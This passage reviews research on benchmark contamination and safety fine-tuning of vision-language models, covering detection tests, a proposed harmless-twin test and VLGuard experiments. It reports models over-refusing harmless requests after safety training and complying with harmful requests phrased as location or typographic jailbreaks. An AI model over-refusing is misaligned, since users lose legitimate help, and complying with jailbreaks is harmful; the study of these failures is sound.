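In the first test, the researchers ask each multiple-choice question with its image, then ask it again with the options shuffled so that the correct answer is in a new position. A model that has memorized "the answer is B" will get the shuffled question wrong. In the second test, they translate an image caption into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning. They then hide one important word in each version and ask the model to fill it in while looking at the image. If the model can complete the original caption but not the new one, it may have seen the original in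 training.

Both tests produce two numbers. The first is the change in the share of correct answers:

Δ = (correct after the change) − (correct before the change)

A clearly negative Δ suggests that the model has seen much of the benchmark. The second number, Φ, is the share of items that the model got right before the change and wrong after it. Φ can reveal individual leaked items even if gains on other items cancel out these losses in Δ.

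To check the method, Song and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on fine-tuning data that included 1,340 test items from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The clean version answered 61.4% of the items correctly, with a Δ of almost exactly zero. The contaminated versions answered 69% to 72% correctly, with a Δ between −2.1 and −3.4. The test detected the leak, but the change in Δ was much smaller than the inflation in accuracy, which was roughly 9 points. Most of the gain remained after the shuffling because the models had learned which answers were correct as well as their positions.

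The researchers then tested 12 models on five benchmarks and concluded that contamination was common, especially in proprietary models and older benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the clearest case on multiple-choice questions, with a Δ of −5.3 on ScienceQA's training items and −2.4 on its test items. GPT-4o had a Δ of −3.7 on captions from COCO, an older image collection. The largest drops on NoCaps, a related caption set, were in two open models, idefics2-8b (−5.1) and Phi-3-vision (−3.6).

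Song and colleagues label a multiple-choice Δ of −0.2 as minor leakage, but with 1,000 to 2,000 items, chance can easily move Δ by a point. The published values of Φ imply standard errors of about 1.1 points for Claude's Δ of −5.3 and 1.3 points for its Δ of −2.4, so the first is very unlikely to be due to chance and the second is borderline. Yi-VL's Δ on one benchmark was +5.2. Memorization can't explain an improvement, so something else, perhaps a preference for certain answer positions, can also shift Δ by several points. Δ doesn't vary consistently with a benchmark's age either. Vintage, a recent set of captioned artworks, produced a Δ of −5.7 for Phi-3-vision and −5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

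The method can also miss known exposure. According to Song and colleagues' review of technical reports, InternVL2's fine-tuning data includes ScienceQA. InternVL2-8B answered more than 92% of both the training and test items correctly, but its Δ was only −0.3 on the training items and +0.8 on the test items. The researchers acknowledge that the method will not detect contamination in a model that generalizes well enough to answer the changed questions.

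Song and colleagues also tested whether leakage began in the text backbone or in multimodal training. They gave six backbones questions from MMStar, a benchmark whose questions should require the image, without the images, and told them to say so if they didn't know the answer. Llama 2 7B, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, got 25.6% right, and the others got between 3.4% and 13.2%. The researchers concluded that some leakage probably happened before multimodal training.

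This is possible, but guessing explains much of the Llama 2 result. The model answered "I don't know" to only 238 of 1,000 questions and got 256 right. Random guessing on the other 762, with four options each, would have produced about 190 correct answers. General knowledge could account for some of the rest. Song and colleagues report that vision-language models with more leakage tend to have backbones with more leakage, but the relationship is weak. Yi-6B had the lowest text-only accuracy of the six backbones, yet its vision-language model had the third-highest Φ.

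The evidence for the multimodal stage comes from technical reports, which show, for example, that Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL2 trained directly on COCO captions. Several other models used datasets that share images with COCO or NoCaps, which is only source overlap. Together, the results make leakage at both stages plausible but don't show how much each contributed.

A control model that can't have been trained on the benchmark would make such results easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues used BLIP-2, an older model with no medical training, to check four ways of detecting leaks. Two of them looked for test items that a model predicted unusually well. Both flagged BLIP-2 about as strongly as the medical models, so the researchers advise against using either without a control. A third method worked better. It tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark in its published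 order than in shuffled orders. On a public copy of the medical benchmark OmniMedVQA, it flagged all five suspected models but not BLIP-2. It also flagged one model on a set of pathology questions, but it flagged BLIP-2 on those questions too, apparently because the published order grouped questions from the same slide.

### Changing the image so that the answer changes

A more direct approach is to alter an item so that the memorized answer becomes wrong. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) change the image and keep the question. In one example, the question is about the speed limit on a road, and the altered image shows the same road with a different number on the sign.

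One detection method flags a model as contaminated if it does worse on altered test items than on the originals. Each altered item has a new correct answer, chosen at random from the wrong options. GPT-4o receives the question, the old answer and the new one, and writes a detailed description of an image in which the new answer would be right. An image generator then draws this image, using the outlines of the original to keep the overall composition. People discard any result that doesn't have one clear answer, which left 440 of 765 items for RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and just under 500 of 1,500 for MMStar.

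To test the method, Park and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the benchmarks themselves for one to three passes. They used both standard fine-tuning and LoRA, which uses less compute by training a small set of added weights. The table shows the percentage of MMStar items each model got right.

| Model and training on MMStar | Original items | Altered items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, none | 37.8 | 69.3 | +31.5 |
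| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, LoRA, three passes | 54.3 | 38.2 | −16.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, standard, three passes | 50.7 | 37.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 62.0 | 78.2 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, LoRA, three passes | 96.0 | 63.6 | −32.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, standard, three passes | 99.0 | 56.0 | −43.0 |

Park and colleagues' method, which compares a model's accuracy on original and altered images, separates contaminated models from clean ones far more clearly than MM-Detect does. They found that earlier tests, including option shuffling, missed some contaminated models or gave inconsistent results. Their method also worked on models trained on reworded questions, which a text search would probably miss. After three passes of LoRA training on a reworded RealWorldQA, LLaVA's accuracy was 20 points lower on the altered images than on the originals. The training images had not been changed, so the model could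 still associate an answer with an image.

The clean models did better on the altered items because the generated images often made the relevant detail larger and clearer. This makes false positives less likely, but it also makes light contamination harder to detect. A model that should gain 30 points and gains only 10 might well have memorized part of the benchmark, but it would pass. In a test closer to accidental contamination, the researchers mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 general training examples and trained for one pass. The model scored 51.8% on the originals and 50.0% on the altered items, a difference of 8 items out of 440. This counted as a detection under the method, but a drop this small could be chance. The leak also hadn't raised the model's score on the original items.

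*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that reinforcement learning after contaminated fine-tuning can also hide the leak from existing detectors. It reports that contaminating an already advanced reasoning model with items that included worked-out reasoning left hardly any trace, and describes minor changes to a benchmark as an inadequate safeguard. Park and colleagues' main experiments used older models that answer without long reasoning, so their clear results may not hold for newer models.

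### Why memorized refusals are harder to detect

None of these tests works on a refusal benchmark without modification. Harmful requests have no answer options to shuffle. The image-altering method fails because a model should still refuse when one harmful request is changed into another. A model that has memorized the original and refuses anything resembling it will get both right, just like a model that understands the request.

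Asking a model to fill in hidden words could still work in principle, since it tests memory of the request and not of the response. But fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict only the answer. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, excluded the prompt from what their model learned to predict. A model fine-tuned this way on harmful requests gets little training in reproducing their wording. It might also refuse to complete a harmful sentence, and a refusal would not show whether it had seen the sentence before.

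The answers aren't much help either. If a model assigns a suspiciously high probability to an unusual answer, such as a specific number, it may have memorized that answer. But a short refusal that opens with "I'm sorry" is predictable after any harmful request, whether or not the model saw the request in training.

### A possible test with harmless twins

The image-altering method works because the change makes the memorized answer wrong. The equivalent for a refusal is to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. This test is a proposed extension of the published methods and has no experimental results yet.

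The tester makes a harmless twin of each benchmark item by changing as little as possible. In a typographic image, a request for help forging a permit might become one for help applying for a permit, with the same font, layout and accompanying text. Among the pairs whose harmful item the model refuses, the tester counts how often it refuses the twin too:

double-refusal rate = (pairs with both items refused) / (pairs with the harmful item refused)

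A high refusal rate alone doesn't prove memorization, because the model may refuse too much in general or have learned to refuse the format. The tester therefore also needs newly written harmful requests in the same format, each with a harmless twin, and some ordinary harmless requests with images. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

| What the model has learned | Twins of benchmark items | Twins of new items | Ordinary harmless requests |
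|---|---|---|---|
| To recognize harmful requests | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| To refuse anything close to a benchmark item | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| To refuse the format | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| To refuse in general | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the second row indicates item contamination. The third indicates format overfitting. The useful number is therefore the difference in double-refusal rate between benchmark items and new ones.

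Editing tools can already make twins, but inefficiently. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) edited unsafe images just enough to make them safe, producing 1,510 pairs. They used the pairs to test whether models can classify images as safe or unsafe, not to look for contamination. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of the rest, so only about one edit in five was usable. Typographic twins would be much easier to make, since the tester can type the new request.

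The new items are essential because models often treat both members of a pair alike without having memorized anything. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed three models 60 pairs of images that differed in one small region, such as the color of a traffic light. The same request was safe with one image and unsafe with the other, and the models had to judge each case. Gemma-3-12B recognized 45 of the unsafe cases but also judged the safe twin unsafe in 22 of those pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-32B made the same mistake in 8 of the 36 pairs whose unsafe case it recognized. The models are older than the benchmark, so they can't have trained on it. Judging safety isn't the same as refusing, and these pairs are deliberately subtle, but a double-refusal rate of 20% or even 50% could arise without any leak.

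When a model judges an unsafe image to be safe, the cause is just as ambiguous. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues counted 78 such errors across the three models, and in 61 of them the model correctly answered a direct question about the dangerous detail. A model can therefore detect the change and still misjudge the danger. In other cases it may not detect the change at all, since Helbling and colleagues found more errors on pairs that an image encoder represented as very similar. A tester could ask a factual question about each edited detail and drop the pairs that the model can't tell apart.

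Small leaks would be difficult to find. Suppose a model refuses every harmful item, half the twins of items it trained on, and 5% of other twins. If 10% of the benchmark had leaked, the model's double-refusal rate would be 9.5% on benchmark items and 5% on new ones. With 500 pairs of each kind, the difference of 4.5 points has a standard error of about 1.6, so the test would probably detect it. If 5% had leaked, the difference would be about 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

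Training on similar pairs, such as VLGuard's safe and harmful instructions for the same image, could also hide a leak. A model trained on both instructions may respond correctly to each from memory, so twins for this test have to be new.

The test's most serious weakness is that it misses a model that remembers only the harmful words of an item. When someone alters an ordinary question, a model that has memorized it tends to repeat the old answer, which is now wrong. But a model that has memorized the exact wording of a harmful request may no longer recognize it once the harmful words are gone. It then answers, as it normally does with unfamiliar requests, and answering is the right response to a harmless twin. The test can still catch a model that remembers an item roughly, by its picture or general layout. Catching a model that remembers only the harmful words requires asking for the same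 harmful thing in different words, because answering would then be a mistake.

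## Controlled fine-tuning on public safety sets

When a model's training data is unknown, researchers can instead fine-tune a model on a safety set themselves and measure what changes. Several teams have done this with VLGuard, and their models refuse nearly every FigStep item even though VLGuard contains none. A near-perfect FigStep score is therefore not evidence that the items leaked into the training data. It isn't good evidence of safety either, because many of these models also refuse most harmless requests.

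### The VLGuard experiments of 2024

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, two of the stronger open models of the time, on the VLGuard training set plus 5,000 random examples from each model's original training data. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

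| Test | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, before | After | MiniGPT-v2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, safe image with unsafe request | 87.46 | 0.90 | 88.17 | 5.19 |
| VLGuard, unsafe image | 72.62 | 0.23 | 87.33 | 12.37 |
| FigStep | 90.40 | 0.00 | 93.60 | 2.00 |
| AdvBench (text only) with an added instruction to agree | 78.27 | 13.08 | 22.50 | 4.81 |

The first two rows come from a held-out split of the training dataset, so large improvements are unsurprising. FigStep is a different dataset in a different format, so its result is more interesting. LLaVA's ASR on FigStep also fell from 88.8% before training to zero afterwards when measured with Llama Guard, which means phrase matching doesn't explain the result. The images in VLGuard seem to have mattered, because fine-tuning on a text-only safety set left the ASR at 87%.

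However, FigStep partly resembles the data these models were trained on. Of the 2,000 VLGuard training images, 800 come from collections of memes and advertisements, which usually contain text. The models had therefore been trained to refuse requests about pictures that contain text, though not pictures that show only text on a white background, as FigStep's do.

Zong and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from 100 to 2,000 samples while keeping the ordinary data constant. A small number of safety samples was enough to reduce ASR on plainly harmful typed requests, and adding more mainly helped against the instruction to agree. They measured this on text benchmarks, so the results don't show how few samples would have brought ASR on FigStep to zero, but they do suggest that a model learns basic refusal from very few samples.

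In another experiment they removed every privacy-related sample and trained on 500 of the remaining images. The model still had an ASR of zero on the 69 privacy-related images in the unsafe part of the test set, though with so few images the true ASR could be as high as about 4%. The category was new to the model, but little else about the test samples was new, because VLGuard's training and test images come from the same collections and their instructions were generated with the same prompt.

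### Recognition or general refusal

These results may mean that the models learned to recognize harmful requests and applied this to new topics and formats. But the models may instead have become much more inclined to refuse, which would produce the same improvement on any test made up entirely of harmful requests.

Both things happened, depending on the ordinary data. Zong and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on XSTest, which has 250 harmless text questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

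| Training data | Harmless questions answered (%) | Unsafe questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 91.20 | 26.50 |
| VLGuard only | 41.60 | 0.00 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.80 | 6.00 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 81.10 | 8.50 |

After fine-tuning on VLGuard alone, the model answered 104 of the harmless questions, down from 228. Its average on two general image-question benchmarks barely changed (61.4 before, 61.6 after), so anyone who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the drop in helpfulness.

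The ordinary examples restored most of the lost answers, leaving a drop from 91.20% to 80.80% that looks like a side effect of safety training. The fine-tuned LLaVA still answered more of the harmless questions and fewer of the unsafe ones than Vicuna, its text backbone, which answered 74.00% and 9.50% respectively. Greater reluctance alone would have led LLaVA to answer fewer of both.

After training with the ordinary examples, LLaVA also distinguished between harmful and harmless requests about the same image. It refused 99.1% of the harmful instructions paired with VLGuard's safe test images, while its answers to the harmless instructions for those images beat GPT-4V's about as often as before training (18.96% of the time, compared with 18.82%). However, it had trained on pairs of exactly this kind and might have been responding to how GPT-4V phrases harmful instructions. FigStep has no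 harmless items, so the model's result of zero on it can't show whether it made the same distinction.

### Over-refusal in newer models

Later teams fine-tuned newer models on VLGuard and got much worse results on harmless requests. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang et al., 2025) used two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty et al., 2026) used two other reasoning models. Both teams also tried the Think-in-Safety dataset, whose answers include written-out safety reasoning. The table shows the percentage of harmless MOSSBench requests that each model refused.

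| Model | Before | After VLGuard | After Think-in-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 27.0 | 98.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 21.0 | 95.0 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 16.3 | 86.7 | 61.3 |
| R1-OneVision | 3.3 | 76.8 | 56.0 |

On FigStep, VLGuard training cut the ASR of the last two models from 81.2% and 69.8% to zero. On MMSafetyAware, another test with harmless items, it raised LLaVA-CoT's refusal rate on those items from 45.1% to 99.8%. For these models, general refusal explains most of the FigStep score.

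The increase doesn't seem to depend on the details of training. Rong and colleagues updated the whole language model over three passes through the data, while Yousaf and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for one and a half passes. Zong and colleagues added ordinary examples to VLGuard, but neither of the other teams mentions doing so, and this may be the main reason for the difference from 2024. Other possible reasons are that the models and the over-refusal test also changed, and that VLGuard's short answers may suit a reasoning model badly.

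General-ability benchmarks were again a poor indicator of the problem, this time in both directions. Yousaf and colleagues found that VLGuard training changed the average over five benchmarks from 61.5 to 60.3 for LLaVA-CoT and from 63.1 to 66.0 for R1-OneVision, so R1-OneVision scored higher on general ability while refusing three quarters of MOSSBench. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, Rong and colleagues saw the average fall from 78.0 to 16.9, which they attributed to overfitting on the safety data and to answers that no longer followed the required format. Lost knowledge can't explain the whole drop, because the model scored 19.2% on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions where guessing would get about half right. Most of its replies must have been refusals or in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

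*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) used far more harmless data. Its training mixtures had between 120 and 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless examples, and 1,548 examples of ordinary image tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on MOSSBench rose only from 15.3% to 24.7%. Without the harmless examples written to counter over-refusal, the model would have ranked first on a test with only harmful requests. It refused at least 99.8% of the harmful requests to locate something in a picture, but it also refused every harmless request of this kind in one of the control sets.

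The answers in the training data matter too. Yousaf and colleagues kept the requests from Think-in-Safety but had LLaVA-CoT write its own answers, guiding it toward safe reasoning and a safe reply. Training on these answers instead of the originals reduced average refusals of harmless requests across two tests from 71.7% to 55.9%, and average ASR from 2.8% to 1.7%. With R1-OneVision, over-refusal fell by a similar amount, but ASR rose from 1.3% to 2.6%.

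In one control run, LLaVA-CoT was fine-tuned on the same requests with its own unguided answers, many of which were presumably unsafe. Its ASR was 51.4%, not far below its 58.1% before fine-tuning. Exposure to the harmful requests alone therefore did little to lower ASR. If this holds more widely, a benchmark whose requests leak into training data without answers should inflate refusal scores much less than one that leaks with refusals.

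Rong and colleagues provide further evidence that VLGuard's requests do not cause the over-refusal. Their own method, SafeGRPO, trains on about 3,000 requests, mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, and rewards the model for refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones. After training, their Qwen3-VL-8B model refused 20.0% of MOSSBench, slightly less than before, and scored 99.6 out of 100 for safety on FigStep. That FigStep score is weaker evidence of transfer than VLGuard's, because the SafeGRPO training set included 300 BeaverTails questions that they had turned into typographic images.

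*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 195 conversations in which a user with a legitimate goal runs into a hazard created earlier on. In one, the user wants to slice tomatoes on a board that held raw chicken. The model passes the safety test only if it deals with the hazard; a generic warning or an uninformative refusal counts as a failure. After VLGuard training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's safety rate fell from 6.2% to 1.2% and its helpfulness rate from 8.4% to 0.3%. Both rates were already low, and these everyday hazards are quite unlike VLGuard's harmful requests, so the result does not test whether VLGuard was contaminated or overfitted. It does show that VLGuard training did not help the model with these hazards, even though a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, handled 92.7% of the cases safely.

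### PRISM's comparison of training sets

To compare PRISM with earlier methods, Li and colleagues ran the same tests on models trained on VLGuard, SPA-VL and other data. They scored JailBreakV-28K's text jailbreaks separately from its questions in the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench formats. MIS-Hard is the harder part of Ding and colleagues' two-image test. MM-Vet-v2, scored by GPT, measures general usefulness on image tasks such as reading text and doing mathematics. The middle three columns show ASR in percent.

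| Model and safety training | Text jailbreaks with an image | FigStep and MM-SafetyBench formats | MIS-Hard | MM-Vet-v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 65.61 | 22.85 | 78.81 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard | 48.82 | 0.03 | 28.12 | 12.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, SPA-VL | 5.64 | 2.36 | 23.56 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, none | 15.71 | 20.23 | 78.02 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, VLGuard | 1.68 | 0.00 | 7.33 | 17.7 |
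| Qwen2-VL, SPA-VL | 1.95 | 5.08 | 30.06 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, Safe RLHF-V | 3.13 | 4.28 | 70.30 | 12.9 |

The VLGuard-trained LLaVA complied with almost half of the text jailbreaks, all of which have an image attached, and its MM-Vet-v2 score barely changed, so it was not refusing every request that came with an image. But it complied with only about two of the 8,000 items in the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench formats. Text jailbreaks are designed to suppress refusals, so they may have overcome a general reluctance that the model would show on ordinary requests. The simplest reading is still that the model learned something from VLGuard about harmful content in images, and that this carried over to both formats and, less completely, to requests with two images.

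Testing only on older formats can also mislead. Someone who tested this model only on the multimodal part of JailBreakV-28K would conclude that the problem was solved, but 28.12% of the two-image requests in MIS-Hard still worked. The gap between the two results doesn't measure contamination, since the two-image requests may be harder.

The Qwen2-VL results are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on VLGuard brought every attack success rate (ASR) below 8%, including on MIS-Hard, a much better result than LLaVA's. But the MM-Vet-v2 score fell from 54.4 to 17.7, as one would expect if the model had started to refuse requests in general. Fine-tuning on SPA-VL preserved far more of the model's usefulness but left the ASR on MIS-Hard at 30.06%.

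A model's usefulness score can fall for reasons other than more frequent refusals. In an example from Li and colleagues, the VLGuard-trained model responds to a harmless calculation task by describing the image. A clearer example is Qwen2-VL trained with Safe RLHF-V, Ji and colleagues' preference-based method. It had the lowest MM-Vet-v2 score of the four Qwen2-VL versions in the table but still complied with 70.30% of MIS-Hard, so something other than refusals must have reduced its usefulness. Determining whether the VLGuard version refuses more would require counting its refusals of harmless requests with images. The MOSSBench results for newer models make a high count likely.

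### An experiment with leaked test items

These experiments all vary the safety dataset as a whole, so none of them measures how much a model gains from training on a benchmark's own items. Measuring that gain would require training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes those items, then comparing them on fresh requests. No multimodal safety study appears to have published this comparison.

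Comparing a single model's results on old and new items is not a substitute for controlled fine-tuning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which label prompts as harmful or harmless, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B did 57.2 percentage points worse on the new prompts, and the paper suggests that it may have overfitted to public benchmarks. But the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harm in a context, so a guard model trained on neither set might also do worse on the new ones.

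The closest published experiment is on text models and concerns over-refusal. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) examined two models trained with Circuit Breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. The original training data included XSTest. Without it, the Llama-based model answered slightly fewer XSTest questions. The Mistral-based model answered far fewer because it had learned to produce gibberish as a defense. Including XSTest clearly affected the XSTest score, but some of the effect may be a real improvement, since training on harmless questions may make a model less prone to refuse in general. Only testing on new harmless questions could distinguish this from memorization.

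*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) could support a second comparison. Its researchers found 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts in their safety training source, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of AdvBench's 520. They dropped the overlapping prompts from the test. Scoring the 196 separately from the other 804, on models trained with and without the safety source, would give a rough estimate of how much the overlap affects scores.

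Zong and colleagues ran the kind of matched comparison needed here, though with harmful training data instead of leaked test items. They retrained LLaVA-v1.5-7B without the 247 samples that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe, which were only about 0.04% of the data. The model's ASR on plain AdvBench requests fell from 10.62% to 5.96% with LoRA and from 6.45% to 5.77% with full fine-tuning. The LoRA result suggests that a very small part of the training data can measurably change refusal, although the difference with full fine-tuning is small enough to be chance.

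Contamination studies of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks have more developed designs. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) trained the same model with and without five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test in its data, then compared the two versions on uncontaminated tests of the same abilities. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) imitated accidental contamination with a mild dose, one pass over the benchmark mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples, and cheating with an intensive dose, three passes over the benchmark alone.

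In a version for refusals, researchers could divide a benchmark at random into halves A and B, keeping near copies of a request in the same half. They would then fine-tune three copies of the same model. The first, a baseline, would use ordinary examples and unrelated safety data. For the second, they would replace some of the safety data with requests from half A, paired with refusals. For the third, they would replace the same amount with requests from half B, also paired with refusals. They would then test all three models on the whole benchmark, new harmful requests in other formats, and harmless requests.

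Because each half is seen in one run and unseen in another, differences in difficulty cancel out:

memorization effect = (average refusal on seen halves) − (average refusal on unseen halves)

In a hypothetical example, the baseline refuses 60% of the benchmark and 60% of the new requests. The other two models refuse an average of 93.5% of the half they trained on, 82.5% of the other half and 65% of the new requests. Their score on trained items is 33.5 points higher than the baseline's. Of these points, 11 come from having seen the particular items (93.5 − 82.5). Another 17.5 come from familiarity with the benchmark's format and style (82.5 − 65), assuming that the general gain is the same on the benchmark as on new requests. Only the remaining 5 would help against new requests. If refusals of harmless requests also rose by 5 points, even that gain might only reflect a greater reluctance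 to answer any request.

Several choices would affect the result:

- **The benchmark needs room to improve.** VLGuard alone already brings LLaVA's ASR on FigStep to zero, so adding FigStep items to a mixture with VLGuard could not show any effect. MIS-Hard would be a better choice for LLaVA-1.5, or the baseline could use weaker safety data.
- **The leaked items should replace other data.** In the comparison from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, the clean model trained on 15,000 samples and the contaminated one on 13,735. This hardly matters for a large effect on reasoning scores, but refusal depends heavily on the balance of harmful and harmless examples, so the balance should be identical in every run.
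- **The dose and timing should vary.** According to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), even one copy of a mathematics test can greatly improve a model's results on it, but further training on fresh data dilutes the effect. A developer who adds a benchmark in the last stage of training may get a larger boost than one whose web crawl picked it up early on.
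- **Some runs should omit the refusals.** They would show whether bare requests have as little effect as the control run by Yousaf and colleagues suggests.

A benchmark of 500 items would be large enough to detect a substantial memorization effect. If the models refused 72% of unseen items and 82% of seen ones, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. A 5-point difference would be borderline, and the researchers would need more items or repeated runs with different random seeds. They would want repeated runs anyway, because fine-tuning results vary from run to run. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model in an hour, and at that speed 20 runs would take less than a day on two processors.

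## Transfer to attack formats and answer forms left out of training

A safety fine-tuning set may teach a model to refuse harmful requests in general, or only in the forms that the set contains. Researchers can test this by leaving a form out of training and testing the model on it. The most direct evidence concerns the form of the answer. Models that refuse a harmful request in conversation often comply when the same request asks them to mark a spot in the picture, and training on a small set of text refusals did not close this gap. Refusal carries over better to new topics than to new answer forms.

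### One request, two forms of answer

Many vision-language models can mark a point or draw a box around something in an image, a task called visual grounding. A robot or a program that operates a computer can act on the coordinates without anyone reading them. To test refusal in this setting, Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair share an image, question and purpose, but one asks for a text answer and the other for a location.

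The pairs come from three benchmarks. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) supplied 659. It matched real photographs with short texts and had people rate the image, the text and the combination separately. Shayegani and colleagues used VLSU items in which the image is harmless but the combination is not. BBQ-V supplied 14,578 questions that ask which person in a picture fits a stereotype. The other 164 come from Asimov-2.0, a set of safety rules for robots that the researchers reversed into harmful goals. Almost 95% of the pairs are therefore about stereotypes, so an average over all of them would be a poor measure of other harms.

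The researchers tested five models and counted a location request as refused if the model declined, returned no location, or marked only irrelevant or safe objects. On VLSU, the models refused an average of 62.9% of requests for text and 19.4% of requests for a location. The averages were 75.9% and 16.7% on BBQ-V, and 43.8% and 12.7% on Asimov-2.0. Every model refused requests for a location less often than requests for text on every benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap on VLSU, refusing 93.6% of requests for text and 74.1% of requests for a location.

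Neither failure to notice the harm nor the lack of a way to refuse fully explains the gap. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on BBQ-V this reasoning favored refusal for 64.5% of the location requests, yet the model still marked a person in more than 99% of cases. When the researchers told Qwen3-VL-8B that it could refuse by returning dummy coordinates, its refusal rate for location requests rose from 9.7% to 39.5% on VLSU but fell from 15.0% to 11.8% on BBQ-V.

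### Refusals trained in one form only

Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a small mixture with 120 refusals, 20 of text requests and 100 of location requests. The rest was harmless requests in both forms and ordinary location tasks. In an ablation, they retrained the model without any of the safety data in one form or the other. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

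| Safety data | VLSU, text | VLSU, location | BBQ-V, text | BBQ-V, location | Harmless MOSSBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0 | 9.7 | 88.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Both forms | 92.9 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 24.7 |
| Text form only | 86.5 | 1.8 | 88.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| Location form only | 95.6 | 94.2 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 55.0 |

After fine-tuning on text-only safety data, the model refused more of VLSU's text requests than before but almost none of its location requests. A model that had learned a general rule about harmful purposes should have improved on both.

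The text-only version in this ablation had only 20 refusals, none of them about stereotypes, so the BBQ-V result can't show whether refusals of stereotype questions carry over. VLSU is the fairer test. The version also kept the 1,548 ordinary location tasks, all of which the model learned to complete. These may have taught it to answer every location request with a location, which could explain why refusal fell below its original level. A run with the ordinary tasks and no refusals would settle this, but the ablation doesn't include one.

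It seems safest to conclude that training on 20 text refusals did not carry over to location requests, rather than that it made the model less safe. The original models more clearly support the broader claim that text refusal training carries over poorly to location requests. They already refused far more requests in text than in location form, and their developers presumably trained them on many more than 20 text refusals.

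Refusal carried over much better in the opposite direction, from location answers to text answers. The model trained on location-form safety data refused more text requests than the model trained on both forms. But it also refused 55.0% of the harmless MOSSBench requests, which ask for text answers, so some of the gain must be general reluctance. Better evidence comes from another version of Qwen3-VL-8B, whose training mixture had 300 location refusals, no text refusals and 1,000 harmless text requests. Its refusal of harmful text requests on Asimov-2.0 rose from 45.7% to 88.4%, while its refusal of harmless MOSSBench requests rose only from 15.3% to 27.0%. The asymmetry may exist because the original model already refused many harmful requests in text, so training only had to strengthen an existing tendency.

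The scoring of location requests can count a lost ability to point as refusal, because a model that can no longer find anything also returns no location. When the researchers removed every example with real coordinates, apparent refusal on VLSU reached 100.0%, but the model's success on PointArena, an ordinary test of pointing, fell from 65.5% to 6.7%. The models in the table don't have this problem, since all of them scored above 65% on PointArena.

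### What each kind of held-out test shows

"Held-out" can mean several things, and Shayegani and colleagues helpfully label each of their tests as a held-out split, dataset, domain or benchmark.

A held-out split is the weakest form of separation between training and test data. The VLSU training and test items are different, and Palaskar and colleagues removed near-duplicate images and used each remaining image only once. But their pipeline can collect several images for one idea, such as the roof of a tall building, so similar scenes may appear in both sets. Gemini 3.5 Flash also converted the training and test requests with the same pipeline, so a model could do well on the test by learning what such requests usually look like.

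BBQ-V is a held-out dataset, since none of its items were in training. However, the training data included stereotype questions that the researchers wrote in the style of BBQ-V and paired with photographs from another collection, so the model had already seen this kind of question.

The results on Asimov-2.0, a domain left out of training, are the best evidence that the training generalized. After fine-tuning on both forms, the model refused 68.9% of the Asimov-2.0 location requests, up from 4.9%. It refused 97.2% of requests aimed at people, but only 59.0% of those aimed at the robot and 64.0% of those aimed at property. Most of VLSU's harm categories concern people, so refusal may have transferred best to targets similar to those in training.

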